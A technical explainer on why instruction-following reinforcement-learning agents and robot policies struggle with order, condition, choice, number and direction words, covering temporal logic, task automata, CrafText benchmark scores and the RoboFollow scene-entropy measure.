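# Instructions about order, conditions, alternatives, number and direction: why reinforcement-learning agents find them hard

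## What it means for an agent to follow an instruction

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated kitchen, a real workbench), receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the simplest version, the agent has a single task. A language-conditioned agent has many tasks, and it chooses its actions based on a written instruction as well as what it observes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this setting from one in which text only helps. For example, a manual that explains how the skulls in a game move will speed up learning, but the game has a goal without it, whereas a language-conditioned agent has no task without its instruction.

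Reinforcement-learning agents follow instructions like "craft a pickaxe" fairly well. They do worse when an instruction specifies an order, a condition, a choice between alternatives, a number or a direction. Knowing exactly what training rewards helps explain why.

### The agent, the instruction and the reward

Each run, or episode, begins with an instruction $x$ and a fresh world. At every step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which usually covers only the part of the world near it, and picks an action $u_t$, such as stepping left or chopping a tree. The world then passes from its state $s_t$ (everything true of it, visible or not) to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$. The agent's policy, $\pi(u_t \mid o_t, x)$, gives the probability of each action for a given observation and instruction. Training looks for the policy that maximises

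$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a late reward worth less than an early one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the instructions, the worlds, and the randomness in both the world and the policy.

This is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning with an instruction added, and it remains standard. For example, *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same form with a goal $g$ in place of $x$. But a goal and a sentence are different things, and *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) treats the goal as hidden. The reward depends on $g$, but the agent receives only the sentence and has to infer $g$ from it, with only the reward to correct a wrong guess.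 Several of the example sentences below come from this benchmark, which gives instructions for a Minecraft-like game.

The simplest reward is sparse: 1 at the step where the agent completes the whole instruction and 0 at every other step. The discounted sum is then $\gamma^{k}$ for an agent that finishes at step $k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes and takes 50 steps scores about 0.36, while one that succeeds in 90% and takes 150 steps scores about 0.20. Training therefore favors the faster policy even though it fails more often. For this reason, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) states its goal without the discount, as the probability that the agent satisfies its task. The success rate, meaning the share of episodes that the checking program accepts, estimates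 that probability.

### Instructions about the end and instructions about the way there

A checker can verify "have a table" from the last state alone. It can't verify "make a table before collecting stone" that way, because the last state may contain a table and some stone whichever came first. For this instruction it needs the trace, the sequence of events from the start of the episode to its end.

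The running example is the instruction "craft a wooden sword before collecting two stones". Let $a$ be the event "craft a wooden sword" and $b$ the event "collect two stones", which happens at the step when the agent collects the second stone. The two traces below leave out the walking and are set in a world where the rock is within reach of the table.

| Order | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
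| 1 | gather wood | gather wood |
| 2 | place a table | place a table |
| 3 | craft a wooden sword ($a$) | craft a wooden pickaxe |
| 4 | craft a wooden pickaxe | mine one stone |
| 5 | mine one stone | mine a second stone ($b$) |
| 6 | mine a second stone ($b$) | craft a wooden sword ($a$) |

Both end with a table, a sword, a pickaxe, two stones and two holes in the rock. Only trace 1 obeys the instruction.

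If the reward were a function of the state alone, $R(s)$, it would have to equal both 1 and 0 at the shared final state $s^{*}$, because trace 1 follows the instruction and trace 2 does not. The reward must therefore take the history as its input, $R(s_0, u_0, \dots, s_t, u_t)$. Such a reward is called non-Markovian, since a Markovian reward depends only on the current state.

Checking the inventory when the agent crafts the sword doesn't always show whether it mined two stones first. The check nearly works in this example, because the inventory happens to keep a record of the past. But suppose the agent mines two stones, puts the second back in its hole, and then crafts the sword. The inventory now shows one stone and the rock has one hole, exactly as if the agent had only ever mined one. The environment therefore can't reliably reward the agent for following the instruction by checking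 only the current state.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove made this point in 1996, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, with the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for coffee earlier. They also explained the problem this creates for learning. Standard methods keep one estimate per state of the reward still to come. If the environment gives the reward at the end of the episode, the right estimate for $s^{*}$ is 1 after trace 1 and 0 after trace 2. If training produces the two traces equally often, the single estimate settles near 0.5, and a method that passes this estimate back to earlier steps gives obedience and disobedience the same credit.

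The agent's choices suffer too. Take "go to the lake, then to the table", and put the agent halfway between them. If it has already been to the lake it should walk one way, and if not, the other. Its surroundings look the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the present observation has to choose in the same way in both, and is wrong in at least one. The agent needs either a memory of its own, such as a recurrent network that carries information from step to step, or some outside record of progress. (An agent that sees only part of the world also needs memory to know where the lake is. That need has nothing to do with the wording, and "go to the lake" creates it just as well.)

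### Eventually, always, until and not

A formal language for traces lets us work out how much of the history the record has to hold. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Pnueli's version describes sequences that never end. Because episodes do end, we need the finite-trace version, which De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

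Number the steps of a trace from 0 to the last. An event such as $a$ holds at step $i$ if it happens at that step. Larger formulas follow from smaller ones, written $\varphi$ and $\psi$:

| Word | Symbol | Holds at step $i$ when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | $\lnot\varphi$ | $\varphi$ does not hold at step $i$ | $\lnot b$: the second stone does not come in at this step |
| until | $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step $k$, with $k \geq i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $k$ | $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$: no two stones until there is a sword |
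| eventually | $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step from $i$ to the last | $\mathsf{F}a$: the agent crafts a sword at some point |
| always | $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to the last | $\mathsf{G}\lnot b$: the agent never collects two stones |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ is short for $\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ is short for $\lnot\mathsf{F}\lnot\varphi$, so both can be defined with "not" and "until".

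The formula for the running example is $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$. Trace 1 satisfies it and trace 2 does not. The logical "until" is stricter than the English one because it requires the agent to get the sword eventually. An agent that stands still for the whole episode obeys "no stones until you have a sword" in everyday English, but it fails $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$. The lenient reading is $(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \lor \mathsf{G}\lnot b$, where $\lor$ means "or". A reader might also take the original sentence to require the stones as well as the sword, which gives $(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \land \mathsf{F}b$, where $\land$ means "and". The English sentence therefore has at least three possible formalizations, and whoever writes the checker has to pick one.

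The same language can express instructions about the final state. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that, on a finite trace, $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("at some point $\varphi$ becomes true and stays true") is equivalent to $\varphi$ holding at the last step. If "table" stands for "there is a table", then the instruction "have a table" is written $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,\text{table}$.

### The task automaton

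Every formula of this kind has a matching automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes as its starting point. A task automaton is a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. For $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ three stages are enough:

- **Open**, where every episode starts. If $a$ happens, move to Done. If $b$ happens without $a$, move to Failed. After anything else, stay.
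- **Done**, which has no way out. The agent has satisfied the instruction whatever it does next.
- **Failed**, which has no way out either.

*Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (2023) works through the same formula with the letters swapped. Trace 1 moves from Open to Done at its third entry. Trace 2 stays in Open for four entries and moves to Failed at the fifth, so the agent crafts the sword too late to satisfy the formula.

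The contradiction over $R(s^{*})$ is now gone, because the pairs ($s^{*}$, Done) and ($s^{*}$, Failed) are distinct and can carry different rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) make the general point that a reward may depend on history when viewed as a function of the environment's state alone, yet depend only on the present when viewed as a function of that state and the current stage. Their example is an office robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on the decorations. It starts in a stage without coffee, moves to a second stage on picking up the coffee, and earns 1 on reaching the office from there. Breaking a decoration in either stage ends the episode without reward.

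The record can therefore be very small. For trace 2, the agent needs only the word "Failed". *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) proves that when the agent can observe the full state, a policy that sees only the state and what remains of the task can earn as much reward as the best policy with access to the entire history. The paper's reward also matches the three stages, giving 1 for satisfying the instruction, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy, and 0 until either happens.

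An automaton with finitely many stages can count only up to a fixed number, such as two or twenty. It also takes events as input, not pixels, so somebody has to supply detectors that recognize events such as the agent crafting a sword.

### Five kinds of construction

A construction is a pattern of wording that fixes how the parts of an instruction relate. Five kinds cause most of the trouble.

| Kind | Example | What the checker has to look at |
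| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | "Craft a sword before gathering two stones." | which event came first |
| Condition | "If you have coal, build a furnace; otherwise, collect wood." | whether the condition held, and what the agent did then |
| Alternative | "Craft only a sword or only a pickaxe." | that one event happened and the other never did |
| Number | "Collect exactly three stones." | how many times an event happened, or how many things there are at the end |
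| Direction | "Place the table two steps to the left of the lake." | where things stand in the last state |

Direction differs from the others because it needs no trace, only a correct understanding of "left" and of which lake is meant. Researchers classify instructions differently. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) sorts robot instructions into inhibition ("do not inspect this"), exclusion from a set, number and ordering, with no category for conditions or directions.

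### Three ways to fail

A failed episode shows that the agent did not satisfy the instruction, and the trace shows which events caused the violation. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, identify these causes exactly by looking for the smallest set of events and non-events that guarantees a violation, and for the smallest change that would undo it. In trace 2, the second stone at entry 5 and the lack of a sword up to that point together guarantee the violation, and deleting the second stone undoes it. The trace doesn't show why the agent mined that stone.

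The agent may have misread the sentence, treating "before" as "after" or ignoring the word. It may have misjudged the scene, for instance by mistaking another item in its inventory for a sword. Or it may have lacked the skill, going for the sword first but failing to find enough wood and wandering off to the rock. These failures need very different remedies, since better language training will not help an agent that cannot find trees.

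Robotics researchers sort failures into similar categories but draw the boundaries differently. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a study of robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, distinguishes task misunderstanding, perception failure and execution misalignment, in which the robot goes for the right target but moves too far or pushes too hard. If the robot takes the wrong object, the study classifies the error as task misunderstanding when the instruction identified the object by its position ("the middle bowl") and as perception failure when it named the object directly. *APT* (2026) counts errors about the instructed target as language errors, separate from errors of physical execution. A robot that grabs a can when told to fetch the milk therefore has a perception problem under the first scheme and, most likely, a language problem under the second, so percentages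 from the two are not comparable.

The stage in which an episode ends partly indicates whether the agent lacked a skill or misread the sentence. An agent that finishes in Failed was at least able to collect two stones. One that finishes in Open, with neither event in its trace, probably lacks a skill, though it may have misread the sentence so badly that it spent the episode on something else. Skill also limits the success rate, so an agent that can craft a sword in only 40% of worlds cannot succeed on "craft a sword before collecting two stones" in more than 40% of them, however well it handles the word "before".

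Comparing an agent's behaviour under two instructions is a better test than inspecting its behaviour under one. A minimal pair is two instructions that differ in one word or in word order and require different behaviour, such as "craft a sword before collecting two stones" and the same sentence with "after". The agent receives both in the same world, along with the plain tasks "craft a sword" and "collect two stones". If it manages the plain tasks but collects the stones first under both "before" and "after", it is most likely mishandling the word. The cause could still lie elsewhere, because doing both tasks in one episode may take more wood or time than doing either alone. Liu and colleagues remove this doubt by fixing the physical state and having the model choose from a short list of possible actions, without carrying any out.

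## Success rates by kind of instruction in the CrafText benchmark

CrafText tests agents on plain tasks, building tasks, spatial instructions and instructions about order in one game world, with a success rate for each group. Volovikova and colleagues trained four agents on it. On the tasks they trained on, the best score for plain achievements was 76%, while no agent scored above 17% on the group named Conditional. Because the groups differ in much more than wording, this gap is not direct evidence that some wordings are harder than others.

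### Scenarios, goals and sentences

CrafText's world comes from Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The player gathers wood, mines stone, crafts tools and deals with creatures that move on their own. Every episode has a new map, and the player sees only part of it.

CrafText adds tasks to this world in three layers. A scenario is a type of task with blanks in it, such as "build a square of some material and some size". A goal fills in the blanks, as in "build a 2×2 square of wood". An instruction is one English sentence that expresses a goal. The dataset has 12 scenarios, 496 goals and 3,924 instructions.

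| Category | Example | Scenarios | Goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achievements | "Forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone." | one, which takes a list of achievements | 164 |
| Building | build a 2×2 wooden square | lines, squares, crosses | 95 |
| Localization | "Place the table two steps to the left of the lake." | placing an object relative to another, water sources | 106 |
| Conditional | "Craft a sword after gathering two stones." | placing after collecting, collecting after placing | 111 |

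The other 20 goals combine two categories, such as building a line after collecting something.

A person who knew the game wrote the checker for each scenario. GPT-4 then wrote the instructions, along with the call that runs the checker with the right parameters. It was told to write five paraphrases of each instruction, using synonyms for the objects and varying their order. So "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace" also appears as "Position a rock a unit to the west of the kiln". Some of the resulting sentences are muddled. One published example, "Arrange the tables in a square pattern using 9 stone blocks", leaves it unclear whether the square should consist of tables or stones, so an agent can fail it without having misread anything.

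Volovikova and colleagues set aside 203 goals and built two test sets. *Paraphrased* contains the training goals in new wording, such as "smelter" for furnace. *New Objects* contains combinations of familiar objects not seen in training. For example, an agent trained to place a stone beside a furnace may have to place a furnace four blocks above a stone.

### How the environment pays the agent

The environment runs the checker at every step. When the checker returns true, the episode ends and the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the episode continues until the agent dies or reaches the step limit.

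Whatever the instruction, the agent also receives Craftax's own reward for each new achievement, divided by 50, so a basic achievement that earns 1 in Craftax earns 0.02 here. Three of the four agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the reward of 1 for completing an instruction to about 0.018 when it lies 400 steps ahead. For a long task, the nearest basic achievement can therefore be worth more to the agent than the instruction.

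Ending the episode at the first success also weakens some prohibitions. One Achievements instruction is to make a wooden pickaxe and avoid making a stone one. In Craftax, a player needs a pickaxe to mine stone, so the agent has to make the wooden one first. If the episode counts as a success as soon as the wooden pickaxe exists, the agent never gets a chance to break the prohibition and passes even if it ignores the word "avoid".

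Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter success rule in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that uses generated plans. They counted any extra achievement as a failure and required the agent to signal when it had finished. Agents given only the instruction succeeded on 10–19% of single goals, compared with 78–87% on single achievements for similar agents in the original benchmark. The two experiments used different training sets, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole drop.

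### The four agents

Three of the agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. These agents differ in how they feed the instruction to the policy.

**PPO-T** uses DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with frozen weights, to turn the whole sentence into a single vector. It joins this vector to the features of the game image and passes both to a recurrent network, which gives the agent the memory it needs for instructions about order. But the policy never receives the separate words, so that one vector has to capture any difference between "before" and "after".

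**PPO-T+** works in the same way, except that GPT-4 first rewrites the instruction as a plan of at most five steps, each at most five words long. The agent receives this plan instead of the instruction.

**FiLM** (feature-wise linear modulation) lets the sentence change how the agent processes the image. Each layer of the image network produces a set of feature maps $h_c$, and the instruction $x$ sets a scale and a shift for each one:

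$$h_c' = \alpha_c(x)\, h_c + \beta_c(x).$$

An instruction about water could in this way amplify the features that respond to water.

**Dynalang** learns a model that predicts what the agent will see and read next, and uses that model to train its policy. It is by far the most complex of the four, with 281 million parameters.

Each agent trained on the Medium part of the dataset for 48 hours, using one Tesla V100 graphics processor. That part covers all four categories but only includes tasks that need fewer than ten steps of preparation and execution. Volovikova and colleagues then tested every instruction in 50 different worlds.

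### The scores

| Tasks | Agent | Conditional | Building | Localization | Achievements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | PPO-T | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Training | PPO-T+ | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Training | FiLM | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Training | Dynalang | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrased | PPO-T | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
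| Paraphrased | PPO-T+ | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrased | FiLM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrased | Dynalang | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| New Objects | PPO-T | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| New Objects | PPO-T+ | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| New Objects | FiLM | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| New Objects | Dynalang | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

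On the training tasks, all four agents score lowest on the Conditional category. FiLM leads on Building and Achievements, but on Conditional it scores less than half as much as PPO-T.

The pattern weakens on New Objects. PPO-T scores almost the same on Conditional (0.12) as on Building (0.13), and PPO-T+ does better on Conditional than on Building or Localization. FiLM's Conditional score rises from 0.07 on the goals it trained on to 0.17 on new goals. Generalization can't explain this rise. Most likely the new goals are easier, perhaps because they require materials that are easier to find. If so, the Conditional score depends heavily on which goals are in the set.

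The Paraphrased totals, 0.05 for Dynalang and 0.36 for PPO-T, can't come from the same weighting of categories, although both agents were tested on the same tasks. For Dynalang to score 0.05, Conditional tasks would have to make up nearly half of the set, which would put PPO-T's total well below 0.36. One of the figures is probably an error, so the category columns are safer to use than the totals.

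### What the Conditional category contains

This category is about order, although its name suggests instructions with "if" in them. Volovikova and colleagues say it tests whether the agent understands the sequence of actions, and their appendix lists two scenarios for it, `place_item_after_collection` with 55 goals and `collect_item_after_place` with 56.

The main text suggests a broader category. Its three examples are a sword after two stones, a sword before two stones, and "only a sword or only a pickaxe", depending on which one the construction needs. None fits either listed scenario exactly, since all three are about crafting and the last is an exclusive choice with no order. The 0.15 is therefore best read as a score for "collect, then place" and "place, then collect". It carries no information about "if … otherwise" and little or none about exclusive choices.

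Directions have their own category, Localization, which uses compass points as well as "left" and "above". Numbers appear within other tasks, as the length of a line, the distance from a lake or the two stones that come before the sword, so the results have no separate column for counting.

### Whether "before" and "after" can be told apart

Both scenario names contain the word "after", but the instructions don't have to. On their conference poster, Volovikova and colleagues illustrate the Conditional category with "Before collecting a stone, place a furnace", which matches the scenario of collecting an item after placing one. An instruction with "before" and one with "after" can therefore express the same goal and share a checker, and the table averages over them. When they analyzed failures, they computed a success rate for each instruction but grouped the rates by object, shape and paraphrase,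 not by order word. Their results therefore can't show whether agents handle "before" worse than "after".

The furnace example also casts doubt on what the checker demands. A player needs to collect stone before making a furnace. Let $a$ be "place a furnace" and $b$ "collect a stone". On the strict reading, $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$, the instruction is impossible. It becomes possible on a looser reading, in which the agent has to collect some stone after placing the furnace and may have collected others earlier:

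$$\mathsf{F}(a \land \mathsf{F}b).$$

The scenario's name fits the looser reading better. Under that reading, though, an agent that always mines stone, places a furnace and mines another stone satisfies both "place a furnace, then collect a stone" and "collect a stone, then place a furnace". The episode ends one event sooner with the second instruction, but the agent can pass both scenarios without reading the order word.

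The checkers may even ignore order. The benchmark's Python Package Index page, *CrafText*, describes a checker as code that takes the agent's state and returns true or false. Unless that state includes some record of past events, such a checker would accept a stone in the inventory and a furnace on the map regardless of which came first.

The low Conditional score is hard to attribute to the order words. If the checkers are strict, some goals may be impossible, which would lower the average. If they are loose, agents could succeed without understanding the order, yet they mostly fail, so at least part of the difficulty comes from something else.

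### Length, materials and skill

The results don't support the idea that Conditional and Achievements tasks differ in success rate because a Conditional task contains two events and an Achievements task only one. In a separate comparison on the Easy part of the dataset, Volovikova and colleagues split the Achievements tasks into single goals ("make a crafting table") and combined goals ("make a crafting table and craft a stone sword").

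| Agent | Single goals | Combined goals | Single score squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-T | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| PPO-T+ | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| FiLM | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The scores for combined goals are identical to those in the Achievements column for training tasks, so that column evidently already reports combined goals. The last column is a rough prediction of what an agent would score if it had two independent chances to fail, and the real scores are close to it. A second event therefore lowers scores, but it doesn't take PPO-T from 0.55 down to 0.15.

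The materials involved may matter more than the kind of instruction. When Volovikova and colleagues averaged success rates by object, tasks with trees scored 0.90, compared with 0.03 for water, 0.02 for iron, 0.01 for coal and 0.00 for plants. Their sample Conditional instruction in the appendix begins "After collecting coal". An agent that understood order perfectly would still do badly on a category full of such goals. But these averages cover every kind of instruction, so coal may score 0.01 partly because it appears mostly in instructions that agents find hard for other reasons.

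Experiments that give agents no sentences help to separate the two. *Craftax* (2024) reports that plain PPO, which collects achievements without following instructions, averages 90% of the optimal reward in the simpler Classic version of the game after a billion steps. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), agents in the full game received goals as labels such as "one stone in the inventory". After a billion steps, they collected one piece of wood in 100% of attempts, nine pieces in 90% and one stone in 96%, but a sapphire or a ruby in only 1%. Agents can therefore learn to collect wood and stone at that scale. If a CrafText agent fails an order instruction that involves only wood and stone, the more likely causes are the sentence, the rare reward or the need to combine the two events. The comparison is only a guide, because these agents and their reward differed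 from those in CrafText.

Language models show the opposite imbalance. Volovikova and colleagues also tested three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, which chose actions from a text description of the agent's surroundings without any training in the game. The models completed 15–21% of single achievements and 7–10% of combined ones. Models of that size easily understand a sentence like "make a crafting table", so nearly all of this failure must come from difficulty playing the game.

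The Building category also mixes different skills. Agents completed a line of two crafting tables in 78% of episodes, a line of three in 20% and a diagonal of three in 7%. Volovikova and colleagues conclude that shapes of more than two blocks are hard, but agents completed a straight line of four stones in 81% of episodes, so the material also matters. No square exceeded 9%. Success rates within Building range from 0% to 81%, a wider spread than any gap between category averages, so the Building average depends heavily on which shapes are included.

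Equal training time doesn't give agents an equal chance to learn every task, because they finish long tasks less often and so get fewer rewards to learn from. Dynalang also has to train a world model, and Volovikova and colleagues suggest that it may need longer, so its score of 0.00 on Conditional tasks is weak evidence about language. More time helped the PPO agents little. In a 60-hour run, PPO-T reached 0.16 on Conditional training tasks and PPO-T+ reached 0.18, each 0.01 above its score after 48 hours. This counts against the idea that they were about to learn these tasks when training stopped.

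### One goal in three wordings

The clearest evidence of a language problem in CrafText comes from a goal with no order word in it. The task is to place two crafting tables in a line, and Volovikova and colleagues found that the success rate depends on the words for the line and for the table:

| Words for the line | Word for the table | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Make a line" | "table" | 0.85 |
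| "Construct a row" | "crafting station" | 0.46 |
| "Arrange a sequence" | "crafting platform" | 0.33 |

The goal, the checker and the skill are the same in all three rows, so the drop of 52 percentage points comes from the wording. The agent can do the task but fails when the sentence uses rarer words. The effect is smaller across the dataset, where the average success rate is 0.37 for instructions without paraphrasing and 0.28 for paraphrased ones.

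The two Conditional scenarios could be used for a minimal-pair test of order. The test would ask for two items that agents can handle, such as wood and a crafting table, in both orders, wording each order once with "before" and once with "after". A strict checker would reject the wrong order.

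## How an agent can score well while ignoring the wording

An agent that ignores the order word in its instruction can still earn half of the available reward, and sometimes more than 90% of it, so training does little to teach it what the word means.

### What an order word is worth in reward

In the running example, $a$ is crafting a wooden sword and $b$ is collecting two stones. Suppose half of the training instructions ask for "a before b" and half for "b before a". The reward is 1 if the agent completes both events in the requested order and 0 otherwise, and the agent cannot tell from the environment which instruction applies. Let $p_{ab}$ be the chance that the agent completes both events when it tries for the sword first, and $p_{ba}$ the chance when it tries for the stones first.

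An agent that always makes the sword first earns $\tfrac{1}{2}p_{ab}$ on average, while one that reads the word earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_{ab}+p_{ba})$. If sword-first is the easier order, reading therefore adds $\tfrac{1}{2}p_{ba}$, half the agent's success rate on the harder order.

| $p_{ab}$ | $p_{ba}$ | Always sword first | Reads the word | Gain from reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
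| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

The third row could easily occur in a Minecraft-like game. The player needs a crafting table nearby to make a sword, so if the rock is far away, collecting the stones first means walking back to the crafting table. An agent with those skills gets 92% of a perfect reader's reward without reading the instruction. CrafText's agents, which succeeded on at most 17% of its order tasks, probably belong in the lower half of this table.

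These figures leave out the discount. If the agent needs 150 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as only 0.22, and the gain of 0.025 drops to about 0.006, less than a third of CrafText's bonus for one basic achievement.

With a sparse reward, the agent also can't tell why it failed. It gets 0 for making the sword first when it should have collected the stones first, and 0 for choosing the right order but running out of time. With $p_{ba} = 0.05$, it has to choose stones-first 20 times, on average, to get its first reward for the right order.

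Habit makes this worse. Suppose an agent with the skills in the third row goes for the sword first in 98% of episodes, whatever the instruction. Over 10,000 episodes it collects about 2,940 rewards under "a before b". Under "b before a" it tries the stones first only 100 times and collects about 5 rewards. If the network turns each sentence into a single vector, as CrafText's PPO-T does, the vectors for the two instructions may be very similar, in which case the 2,940 rewards strengthen the sword-first habit under both.

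*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a more general form of this problem. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so whatever it already does well dominates that data. The agent can then end up learning one thing at a time, even where learning several at once would be better, and its performance goes through a series of plateaus.

Researchers can make rewards less scarce, for instance by using a curriculum that starts from easy tasks or by relabelling failures. *HIGhER* (2019) uses a learned model to pair a failed episode with an instruction that the episode did satisfy. Relabelling would turn a wrongly ordered episode into a correct example of "a before b", but would not produce any examples of stones-first behaviour.

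### A text game without its instructions

TextWorld is an engine for text games, in which the player reads descriptions and picks commands from a list. In its cooking games, a cookbook contains the recipe. The player earns a point for each required ingredient, for each cutting or cooking step, for preparing the meal and for eating it, but none for opening the cookbook.

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, tested GATA, then one of the strongest reinforcement-learning agents for these games. It opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. When they trained it on games without the recipe, the prompt to open the cookbook or the reminder to pick up a knife, its points and success rate barely changed.

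Partial points probably explain how GATA scored at all, since picking up and cutting the food at hand will sometimes match the recipe by luck. On games with one extra preparation step, its success rate was only about half its share of the points. When Tuli and colleagues forced GATA to open the cookbook on its first move, it did no better, so failing to open the cookbook was not the whole problem. They treated each recipe as a list of things to do in any order, so their test concerns reading in general and provides no evidence about order words.

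### When the scene gives the task away

Most of the recent evidence comes from robots, which are trained differently. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and outputs movements. Developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of correctly performed tasks, each paired with an instruction. This training raises the probability of the recorded movements and uses no reward.

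All the VLA models below learned their test tasks from demonstrations, so the argument about reward applies only in part. A robot's lack of skill can't hide what a word means during training, because each demonstration shows the right behaviour even if the robot can't yet produce it. But the wording still helps only if it adds information that the camera image lacks.

This can be made exact. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $u$ the recorded movement. Let $H$ be entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, so that $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* both derive the bound

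$$H(u \mid v) - H(u \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is how much the instruction improves the prediction of the movement. If every scene in the data comes with only one instruction, the right side is 0, and a policy that sees only images can fit the demonstrations as well as one that also uses the instruction. Both papers add that training will tend toward the image-only policy because it is simpler, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the bound.

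*LangForce* (2026) compares two versions of a policy on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The version trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, and the version trained with them succeeded in 47.8%.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, show that a model can succeed while ignoring its instruction if the scene identifies the task. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tasks come in separate suites. In the Goal suite, ten different tasks share one scene. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the arrangement identifies the task. They kept each starting scene but replaced its instruction with that of another task that was possible there. The VLA model OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of Goal episodes but in at most 1% of Object episodes, where it kept doing the scene's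 usual task. With gibberish instructions, its success rate on the Object suite was still 97–100%. A single policy trained on all the suites showed the same difference between Goal and Object.

Training also matters. π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, obeyed the swapped instruction in 28% of Object episodes. Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy ignore the wording by painting a coloured square in a corner of every Goal training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the image alone identified the task. The policy still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, probably because it fitted the data through the instruction, which its base model could already process, before it learned anything about the square.

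A policy can also process an instruction without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that changing the instruction altered the movements that policies computed internally, and that random sentences altered them most. But the robots still tended to go for the original target.

### RoboFollow: many tasks in one scene

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a simulated benchmark in which the scene doesn't give the task away. They measure this with scene entropy:

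$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_{s} w_s H_s, \qquad H_s = \sum_{t} q_{s,t}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s,t}}.$$

Here $s$ is a starting scene without its instruction, and $w_s$ is its share of the training demonstrations. Among the demonstrations that start from that scene, $q_{s,t}$ is the share that show task $t$. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They fall into six groups that share a starting scene, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. Within a group all tasks are equally common, so a group of $K_s$ tasks has an entropy of $\log_2 K_s$ bits, weighted by its share of the 75 tasks:

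$$H_{\text{scene}} = \tfrac{64}{75}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{7}{75}\cdot 2.807 + \tfrac{4}{75}\cdot 2 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 \text{ bits}.$$

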